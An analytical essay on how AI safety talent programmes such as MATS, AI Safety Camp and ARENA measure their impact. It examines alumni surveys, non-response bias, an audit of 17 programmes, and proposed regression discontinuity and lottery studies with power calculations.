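The organisers proposed spending between $60,000 and $300,000 a year, and the assessors assumed about 100 participants. The two middle rows of the table show the assessors' estimates. The other two rows were calculated in the same way, using the lowest and highest shares the assessors considered.

| Share who become researchers because of the camp | Cost of each at $60,000 a year | Cost of each at $300,000 a year |
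|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (the survey, if nobody else was converted) | $37,000 | $187,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 21% (everyone with a first publication) | $2,900 | $14,000 |

Holton and Yagudin's summary gives a cost of $12,000 to $30,000, which leaves out both their cheapest and most expensive cases. The calculation also combines a success rate from past camps with a budget for future ones. The camp had grown from 32 participants in its fourth round to 130 in its ninth, and a larger camp might attract less committed people, or more newcomers who could still change direction.

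The assessors compared these costs with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many independent AI safety researchers. Its grants for people training to do this research averaged $53,000 for a year. Even if every such grant produced a new researcher, the camp's cost per new researcher would be similar or lower. But people usually attend the camp at an earlier stage, and some alumni later need a training grant, so a funder may have to pay for both.

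In the comments, the assessors also made an estimate in the Center for AI Safety's unit, the quality-adjusted research year. They first estimated 333 of these years per million dollars, assuming that each new researcher does ten years' worth of work. A commenter pointed out that under the Center's discount rate even an endless career is worth only five years, and that the Center gives engineers much less weight than scientists. The assessors revised their figure to about 75 and added that a three-year delay before people enter the field would halve it. These estimates would still be two to four times the Center's figure for ML Safety Scholars, but they depend on the same uncertain conversion rate.

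### What MATS alumni were doing in 2024

MATS pays its fellows and pairs them with experienced researchers. Kidd, who helps run it, put its acceptance rate at about 15% in early 2024 and said many rejected applicants were already very capable researchers or engineers. Without such a programme, he thought, junior researchers would apply for funding, move to a city with a research community and hope that a mentor answered their emails. An organiser of AI Safety Camp agreed that this alternative was the right comparison for MATS, but not for the camp.

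In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (methods for keeping an AI safe even if it has bad intentions). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. Because more than half of the alumni didn't reply, the share of all alumni doing such work could be anywhere from 36% to 90%.

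The two groups may be in very different positions. Some independent researchers have a grant and a project they chose, but others may be filling time between job applications. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs "for years" and found short-term grants too stressful. If only the 49% count as having found a place in the field, the bounds fall to about 23% and 77%.

One respondent (1.4%) was working on making AI more capable, which many people in AI safety consider harmful. Two more alumni doing this work replied too late for MATS to include them. Counting them would raise the figure to three out of 74, or 4%. MATS considers that figure misleading because other alumni also replied late, but a few missing people can easily change a percentage this small.

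Only 8% of alumni said MATS had contributed nothing to their progress in job applications. Others credited it with improving their skills or giving them something impressive to put on a CV. This is good evidence that alumni found the programme useful, but some of those it helped might have been hired without it.

MATS also found that 30% would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that people this motivated are the most likely to have found their own way into alignment research. They do seem highly motivated, but they may have been willing to go without a stipend because they couldn't get the mentors anywhere else, in which case MATS could have made a large difference to them.

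### "Possibly" and "probably"

In the same survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure is separate from the 78% for employment, and it presumably covers only those who had published alignment research, since they were 68% of respondents.

The two answers mean very different things. Someone who thinks there was a one-in-five chance that they wouldn't have written their paper without MATS can truthfully answer "possibly". Suppose that "possibly" means a 20% chance and "probably" an 80% chance, and that 78 of 100 people with one publication each gave one of these answers. MATS was then responsible for about 16 publications if all 78 said "possibly", and about 62 if they all said "probably". When the answers are combined, readers can't tell which figure is closer to the truth, and they may conclude that 78% of the publications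 depended on MATS.

Even a confident "probably" would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because the question was about a particular piece of work. The most common type of publication was a LessWrong post. Someone who hadn't spent the summer at MATS almost certainly wouldn't have written the same post, but might have written another just as good.

Respondents could also give several answers about the same outcome. One alumnus, who had organised two conferences, said that probably no version of this would have happened without MATS, but also that MATS had sped it up by less than six months and by more than six months. These answers may refer to different conferences, but they would contradict one another if they described the same one.

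### Later figures for MATS, and 647 profiles from nine fellowships

After the 2024 survey, MATS staff wrote that they were separately researching where every alumnus had ended up. MATS later reported in a recruitment post that 80% of pre-2025 alumni were working on AI safety or security. If that figure comes from tracing everyone, people who ignored the survey were about as likely to be working in the field as those who answered, and non-response bias was small. But "safety or security" is broader than alignment and control, and the figure depends heavily on whether part-time work counts. When MATS followed up scholars who had stayed on for an extension in 2024, 61% were working full-time on AI safety about five months later and another 22% were doing some related work.

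In 2026 Kidd said that MATS was preparing an updated impact analysis, which doesn't appear to have been released. A website called *MATS fellow selection* (2026), dated 10 May, analyses a survey that 123 alumni answered in the third quarter of 2025. It names no author or publisher, but someone at MATS or working for it probably made it, since it uses application scores and mentors' ratings and recommends changes to the next admissions round.

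According to the website, the survey attracted engaged and successful alumni, so its results are an upper bound on MATS's impact. The employment figures also contain more basic errors. Across all cohorts in the MATS alumni analysis, 101 of 106 people (95%) are listed at AI safety organisations and 86 (81%) at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI, so at least 81 people would have to belong to both groups. The written summary gives the share at safety organisations as "50–80%+", but the lowest figure for any cohort in the table is 83%. The summary also ranks professional connections above skills as a benefit of MATS, although skills received the most mentions (32, against 24 for connections). Until someone corrects these errors, the employment figures aren't usable even as an upper bound.

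Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS, to estimate that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. Clay decided who counted using AI tools and his own judgement, without a formal definition, and calls the result "directional". About 4.5% were at frontier labs but not on a team explicitly devoted to safety.

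Clay could find only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who leave the field have less reason to mention it. If he found half of all alumni, and only 40% of the other half were still in AI safety, the true share would be 60%. His sample also includes some people who were still in a fellowship, and 11% of the sample went on to another fellowship, so "working in AI safety" may sometimes mean more training. His estimate matched the one from MATS, which encouraged him, but MATS supplied a third of his profiles, so the two estimates aren't independent.

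### ARENA's question about the right career

ARENA, a full-time course in London that lasts up to five weeks, teaches the machine learning skills that safety researchers need. It describes itself as not truly entry-level. Its reports are useful here because staff ask participants at both the start and the end how confident they are, out of 10, that AI safety is the right field for them.

The average answer among ARENA's 33 participants in autumn 2024 rose from 7.7 to 8.2. Two people became less sure, which the staff considered a useful result for someone testing their fit. In early 2026, ARENA surveyed all 29 participants both times, and the average rose from 8.3 to 8.7. Both increases were small, and participants were already fairly certain at the start. ARENA had about 370 applications for the 2026 course and chose people partly for how likely they were to pursue AI safety rather than other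 AI work, so the group would have been confident even if the teaching changed nothing.

Participants' career plans were similar each time. At the end of the 2024 course, four people had full-time AI safety jobs lined up and 24 were applying or planning to apply. In the sixth round, ARENA counted four people with confirmed offers and 23 applying or planning to apply, with some overlap. The 2026 summary lists 24 who were applying or planning to apply, and four already in recruitment processes. Since most of these people presumably wanted such a job when they applied to ARENA, their plans don't show what the course added.

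ARENA also asks participants how long they would have needed to learn the material alone. In 2026 the average answer was 9.4 weeks, compared with four weeks of teaching, so by their own estimate the course saved them about five weeks. This counterfactual is easier to judge than whether they would have had a different career, because people have some experience of how quickly they learn. Their estimates may still be wrong, since someone studying alone might have given up or skipped the parts they didn't need.

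### Asking participants and asking outsiders

AI Safety Camp is the only one of these programmes with both kinds of estimate. Among those who answered the survey, 17% called the camp pivotal, about twice the 8% for whom assessors judged it pivotal from public records. This is weak evidence that participants give the programme too much credit, because the two groups came from different sets of camps and, with only 24 survey answers, a gap this large could easily be due to chance. A better test would have been to ask the 101 people whom the assessors traced whether the camp was pivotal for them, then check how often their answers matched the assessors' judgements.

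Participants know whether they had another offer or were about to give up, but they tend to feel grateful to a programme they enjoyed. Outsiders have less reason to be generous, but they have to guess participants' intentions from their CVs. BlueDot's staff were in between when they sorted their alumni, because they had the application forms but were judging their own course.

Outsiders may also overestimate how well they can judge this. In the unsigned MATS analysis, information from participants' applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in their mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. If a full application predicts performance in a programme this weakly, a list of publications is unlikely to show how someone would have done without the programme.

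Neither method deals well with people who attended several programmes. MATS quotes an alumnus as saying that Apollo Research, a non-profit founded to test AI systems for deception, would not exist without MATS. AI Safety Camp's organisers list two of Apollo's founders among their alumni. Both programmes may have been necessary for Apollo to exist, so each could truthfully claim credit, but adding up the claims would count Apollo twice.

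## An audit of 17 programmes and the comparison nobody has published

MATS and AI Safety Camp have published more about their alumni than most programmes, but neither has compared those alumni with similar people who didn't take part. In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited how 17 programmes measured their impact and found that none had published such a comparison.

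In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters says she used AI to search for the programmes' claims and then checked every figure against the live page. She covered MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, PIBBSS, SPAR, Pathfinder, the Global Challenges Project, Kairos, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp, Apart Research, Talos, Astra, Anthropic Fellows, MARS, ERA Cambridge and the Horizon Fellowship. Kairos in effect appears three times, since it also runs SPAR and Pathfinder. Most of the 17 are for people who already want to do research or policy work, and none is a student group's reading fellowship.

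| What the programme had published | Programmes (of 17) |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, such as rejected applicants or matched non-participants | 0 |
| The response rate for the survey behind its outcome claims | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Outcome measures it had fixed before a cohort began | 0 |
| Caveats about its method beside its headline figure | 2 |

Fixing the measures in advance matters because otherwise a programme can choose whichever definition of success looks best. Suppose 12 of 30 alumni have full-time AI safety jobs, another six work on AI safety part-time, and six more are in further training. The programme could truthfully advertise a success rate of 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on which groups it counts.

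Thomas-Walters found some of the highest figures in recruitment and fundraising material. LASR Labs said only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security, and Talos gave its 70% figure (58 of 83) only in a donation appeal. She also noticed that the richest organisations tended to share the fewest details, while AI Safety Camp, with a small budget, had paid for an outside assessment. Kidd replied that the camp did so because its fundraising had largely failed, and that better-funded programmes had little incentive to do the same. If he is right, funders have paid for these programmes without requiring published evaluations.

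Two of her generalisations go too far, though neither changes the main finding. She writes that every programme that mentions a counterfactual relies on what participants say, but AI Safety Camp's assessors also judged the counterfactual from public records. She also says that all 17 programmes turn away a large majority of applicants, but BlueDot offered places to 342 of 450 in 2022.

The audit prompted one organisation, ML4Good, to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good runs AI safety bootcamps and wasn't on the audit's list. According to ML4Good, the assessment includes a response rate, a full cost per outcome and outcome measures that staff chose before surveying alumni. It has no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to include one for its next cohort.

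No programme appears to have published a comparison since then. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) contains the newest dataset covering several programmes. It sorts the projects at four fellowships by research theme, which shows what fellows work on but not what they would have done without the fellowship.

### When a new job adds a worker

Even a good comparison of participants and non-participants would address only the first of Thomas-Walters's two tests, whether the person would have got the job anyway. The second is whether someone equally good would have taken the job, and none of the 17 programmes had published anything on it. The closest evidence Thomas-Walters found was from 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases in which it had put forward someone the employer wasn't otherwise considering. This shows that 80,000 Hours found candidates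 the employers had missed, but not that the employers' next choices would have been worse.

The effect on the field also depends on what happens to the employer's second choice. She may take another AI safety job and push someone else out of that one. The field gains a worker if this chain ends at a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, but not if it ends with a good candidate giving up on AI safety. Which outcome is more likely depends on whether AI safety is short of people or jobs.

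As evidence on this, Thomas-Walters cites *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026), a review of everything its author could find in late April on hiring in the field. It suggests that the field lacks senior mentors, experienced operations staff, grantmakers and people who can build new programmes. Żurek also estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. Kidd estimates that the field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time staff, so that year's fellows would equal at least half of the field.

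That makes it fairly likely that an employer filling a junior research post has another good applicant. Kidd (2023) had already accepted in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* that producing more aspiring researchers than there are jobs was a real concern. But the evidence is thin, and Żurek warns that the only available sources are often outdated or unreliable. In a separate set of interviews, one organisation reported 670 applications for a single post, while other people described posts that stayed open for months. Either many applicants lack what employers need or employers are too cautious about hiring them.

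Junior researchers may also become the senior mentors that the field lacks, and a few start organisations that create jobs. Counting who fills today's vacancies would miss both benefits. A programme can also save employers time by screening applicants. Thomas-Walters accepted that this is a real service even when it adds no workers.

She suggested asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied. This is almost a one-question survey, and the answers would be much better evidence on the second test than anything a graduate could report.

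### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

For the first test, Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff. Researchers have used this method to study early-career research grants and a start-up accelerator, where applicants were also scored.

A hypothetical fellowship marks applications out of 100 and admits everyone who scores 70 or more. Eighteen months after the admission decisions, an evaluator checks who is working full-time on AI safety, the main outcome Thomas-Walters recommends. For simplicity, each group in the table has 100 applicants.

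| Application score | Got a place? | Working on AI safety after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59 | No | 10% |
| 60–64 | No | 14% |
| 65–69 | No | 18% |
| 70–74 | Yes | 32% |
| 75–79 | Yes | 36% |
| 80–84 | Yes | 40% |

The average is 36% for those admitted and 14% for those rejected, a gap of 22 points. Much of that gap would exist without the fellowship, because people with higher scores do better on both sides of the cutoff. Each step up the table adds four points even between two groups that were both rejected.

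Comparing only the two groups next to the cutoff reduces the gap to 14 points, but this still overstates the effect, since the admitted group has slightly better scores. The evaluator draws a line through the results on each side and extends both lines to the cutoff, which is half a step from each of the two nearest groups. The line for applicants below the cutoff reaches 20% there and the line for those above it starts at 30%, so the estimated effect of a place is 10 points.

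As an equation, with $S$ for the score and $D$ equal to 1 for people who got a place and 0 for everyone else,

$$\text{chance of working on AI safety} = a + b\,(S - 70) + \tau D$$

where $a$ is the chance at the cutoff without a place, $b$ is the slope and $\tau$ is the jump. An evaluator would usually let the slope differ on the two sides and leave out people far from the cutoff, in case the true relationship is curved.

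The method assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at 70. If staff raise a favourite's score from 69 to 71, people just above the cutoff will have an advantage that people just below it lack. An evaluator can look for this by checking whether there are suspiciously few 69s, or whether applicants' earlier experience also jumps at the cutoff. BlueDot would have trouble meeting this assumption, because in 2024 its staff reviewed the "neutral" applicants a second time before choosing among them.

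Thomas-Walters thinks small differences in score mean little. She cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers and later revised his ratings. The average change was 0.05 on a ten-point scale, but the standard deviation was 1.37, so individual ratings often moved by a point or more. He had initially rated one of the two strongest performers "below average". These were one person's impressions rather than application scores, but they suggest that experts often misjudge people early.

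The simplest version of the study she proposes would use old application scores, which she believes every programme has. This would be harder at MATS. According to the unsigned analysis of MATS admissions, the summer 2026 cohort was the first with a central review. About 2,200 people applied, and roughly the top 600 reached a final stage, where mentors ranked them and MATS made about 120 offers. Passing the score cutoff therefore gave applicants only a chance of a place.

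An evaluator can adjust for this by dividing the jump in employment by the jump in the share of people with a place. But if one in ten of those just above the cutoff got in, and a place raised their chance of an AI safety job by 10 percentage points, employment at the cutoff would jump by only one point. Comparing the last person each mentor accepted with the first on that mentor's waiting list would be more promising.

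### Too few applicants near the line

Small cohorts are a serious obstacle. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true shares who enter the field with and without the programme. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

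A regression discontinuity needs more people than a randomised trial because everyone with a place also has a higher score than everyone without one, so the analysis has to separate the effect of the place from the relationship between scores and outcomes. If scores are spread evenly on both sides of the cutoff and that relationship is linear, it needs about four times as many people.

| Share without a place | Share with a place | Simple comparison: people per group | Regression discontinuity: people per side |
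|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80 | 310 |
| 20% | 30% | 290 | 1,160 |
| 5% | 8% | 1,060 | 4,200 |

The invented fellowship above had 300 people on each side, too few to reliably detect a 10-point jump. With real data, the 95% confidence interval around that estimate would run from about −4 to 24 points.

Even a simple comparison of 30% with 20% would require three MATS cohorts of the present size, about ten ARENA cohorts, or about 20 cohorts at LASR Labs, which takes 12 to 16 people at a time. BlueDot is large enough to run a study alone, but an introductory course may have a smaller effect on careers, like the one in the last row.

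Thomas-Walters therefore recommends pooling data from several programmes. An evaluator could record how far each applicant was from their own programme's cutoff, put those distances on a common scale and estimate the average jump in outcomes at the cutoff. This average wouldn't show which programmes worked. The evaluator would need to identify people who had applied to more than one programme, since applicants rejected by one often become fellows at another.

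Those people complicate the records and also make the effect look smaller. Suppose a place raises someone's chance of entering the field from 20% to 30%, and 40% of rejected applicants join another programme that helps them just as much. Then 24% of the rejected group will enter the field, and the measured jump falls from ten points to six. A simple comparison would now need about 860 people per group to detect it. Six points would be the right answer for a funder deciding whether to close one programme, but it would understate the loss if all of them closed.

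Competition for jobs can have the opposite effect. Suppose 100 fellows and 100 near-miss applicants compete for the same 50 jobs, and each group would have got 25 without the programme. If the fellows now get 30 and the others 20, the fellows have a 10-percentage-point advantage, but the field still has 50 workers. So a programme could do well in a regression discontinuity study while failing Thomas-Walters's second test entirely.

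Consent is another problem, because applicants gave their details to get a place, not to take part in a study of their careers. Thomas-Walters says that a programme would need either to ask for their consent to the study or to document why it has a legitimate interest in using the data. It should also replace names with codes and report nothing about individuals. Asking for consent could bring back non-response bias, because rejected applicants have less reason to agree. For future rounds, she suggests adding a consent checkbox to the application form.

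### The best applicants are nowhere near the cutoff

Several commenters objected that the method ignores the people who matter most. One, who rates applicants for ML4Good, agreed that the 15th and 16th candidates are very similar, but said that the bootcamp exists mainly for the best three, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. A study of people near the cutoff would leave those three out.

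Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to enter AI safety without a programme's help, so a programme may make the most difference to people near the admission cutoff. She accepted that her method estimates the effect only for those people. The estimate would help a funder decide whether a programme should take 70 people instead of 60, but not whether the programme should exist.

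Her reply is convincing about whether people enter the field, but less so about what they do there. An outstanding applicant who was certain to become a researcher might found an organisation only because she met her co-founder at the programme. Checking whether she had a full-time job 18 months later would not reveal this.

### A conference study with a comparison group

The closest example Thomas-Walters found in the effective altruism movement is a study of a conference. Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) surveyed people before EAGxAustralia, a weekend event they helped organise in Melbourne in September 2023, and again about six months later. They asked the same questions of people who hadn't attended, whom they found mostly through a mailing list and Facebook groups.

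They then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among non-attendees from the change among attendees. If attendees' average rating of a cause rose by 0.3 points and non-attendees' rose by 0.2, the estimated effect of the conference would be 0.1 points. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that their ratings would have changed by the same amount if nobody had attended.

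The groups started at different levels. Attendees had been to 5.7 effective altruism events in the previous six months, compared with 3.1 for the others, and had 12.9 friends in the movement, compared with 4.9. But they had donated much less (A$839 compared with A$2,430). Fodor and Tidmarsh suspect that more of the attendees were students, but they hadn't asked anyone's age.

The two groups' changes did not differ significantly on 19 of the 20 numerical measures, including how much priority people thought the movement should give to AI risk. The exception was donations, which rose by A$43 among attendees and fell by A$1,263, or about half, among the others (p = 0.004). The timing of the surveys may explain this gap. Each survey asked about the previous six months, and many Australians donate in June, just before the tax year ends, so the September survey included those gifts and the March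 one didn't. After Fodor and Tidmarsh removed three donors who seemed to fit this pattern, the gap shrank to A$341 and was no longer significant.

The study was too small to show that the conference had no effect. Only 78 people completed both surveys, including about 15% of the event's attendees. One commenter calculated that a study this size had a 23% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points, the change that would result if a fifth of attendees moved up one step on a scale. An 80% chance would require about 200 people per group.

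Fodor and Tidmarsh argued that their survey must have been sensitive enough because it detected the differences between the groups at the start. But those differences were very large, and a weekend conference would probably change people far less. Their results still make a large average effect unlikely. As another commenter noted, the survey could have missed one only if attendees would otherwise have lost a lot of interest over those six months while non-attendees didn't.

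A member of the team that supports these conferences welcomed the study but didn't expect to change strategy because of it. The team thinks most of the benefit comes from a few people who find a job or a collaborator, and a survey of 78 people could easily miss them. Fodor and Tidmarsh had raised the same possibility. For larger conferences, they suggested taking about 60 borderline applicants and admitting half at random. This would remove the selection effect, but with 30 people in each group, the trial would reliably detect only a very large change, such as a rise from 20% to 53%.

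An accident occasionally provides a better comparison than an organiser could arrange. In 2012 a hurricane forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting. *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (de Leon and McQuillin, 2018) used the cancellation to study what academics gain from presenting their work, and found that presenting an article at the conference raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points. The sample of 29,000 articles was large enough to detect an effect of that size.

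### Would a lottery cost too much?

The longest argument in the comments on Thomas-Walters's audit was between Kidd, now MATS's chief executive, and commenters familiar with evaluation in global health. Kidd defended MATS by citing its alumni survey and its focus on speed. One commenter replied that participant surveys are among the weakest forms of evidence, because people's opinions of a programme often prove wrong when tested. The commenter suggested that MATS choose at random among its best applicants for one round and then follow all of them, perhaps for three to five years.

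Kidd thought the drawbacks of a trial would be too great. Because he expects AGI soon, he considers every cohort important, and he worried that slightly weaker fellows would waste the best mentors' time. Mentors volunteer and choose their own fellows, and MATS can't make them accept someone they don't want. The results would also take 6 to 18 months. He asked what MATS would learn that could justify these drawbacks. The commenter answered that a trial might show, for example, that the programme helped people get more jobs but not better ones, and MATS could then change the programme.

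Choosing between applicants by lottery loses very little if a mentor would be equally happy with any of them. But to put 80 people in each group, enough to detect a rise from 20% to 40%, MATS would have to fill two thirds of a 120-place cohort by lottery. It could instead allocate 20 places at random in each of four cohorts, which would disrupt mentors much less but take longer.

Some commenters thought it unfair to turn away a top applicant by chance. Others replied that rankings of good applicants are mostly noise, so an open lottery might be fairer than pretending to know who is best. One proposed giving the losers a certificate showing they had qualified.

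Thomas-Walters argued that Kidd's urgency was a reason to prefer her own design, which looks back at past applicants and denies nobody a place. She also thought his emphasis on speed made MATS easier to test, because an evaluator can look up when each applicant started their first AI safety job. In MATS's survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Those answers depend on alumni imagining their lives without MATS, so the dates on which near-miss applicants found work would be more reliable evidence.

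Her design would still take time if it relied on the new central scores, because the summer 2026 applicants won't reach the 18-month mark until late 2027. For earlier cohorts, an evaluator would have to use the mentors' separate rankings.

The commenter who wanted a lottery also distrusted retrospective studies, because MATS could run one privately and publish it only if the results were good. The usual safeguard, which another reply in the thread recommended, is to publish the outcome definitions and planned analysis before anyone sees the data. Ideally, whoever judges whether an applicant counts as working on AI safety wouldn't know whether that applicant had got a place.

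### Private reviews and public standards

Kidd also doubted that an outside evaluation would necessarily be better than what funders already do. He wrote that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but had never published them. A commenter replied that a grantmaker's job is to compare possible grants, which differs from measuring what a programme caused. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommends health programmes but relies on specialists to measure whether the treatments work.

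Kidd then clarified that he would prefer an independent review by a capable team, and said he would fund a "GiveWell for AI safety" if he didn't have a conflict of interest. He worried that few people have the expertise for such a review. Nobody can directly observe a fall in the risk of extinction, and researchers even disagree about whether some well-known safety techniques have done more good than harm.

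This is a good reason to have experts judge whether a researcher's work is valuable. It matters much less for comparing how often people who got into a programme and people who narrowly missed out went on to enter the field. An evaluator with no opinion on alignment could make that comparison using application scores and LinkedIn. The private reviews may be excellent, but applicants, other funders and rival programmes can't learn from them or check how the reviewers estimated the counterfactual.

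It is hard to improve a programme without knowing which parts help people. That weakens one commenter's case for dismissing the whole exercise, which was that the programmes obviously work and should spend the money on getting better.

In a review of its grants for career programmes, Coefficient Giving wrote that applicants monitored their outcomes in very different ways, and that it was considering a project to set clearer standards. Thomas-Walters would like common measures across the field. The programmes would have to agree, for example, on whether a part-time job or another fellowship counts as working in AI safety, and on how long after the admission decision to check. Most of them are too small to run a useful study alone, and without this agreement an evaluator couldn't pool their results.
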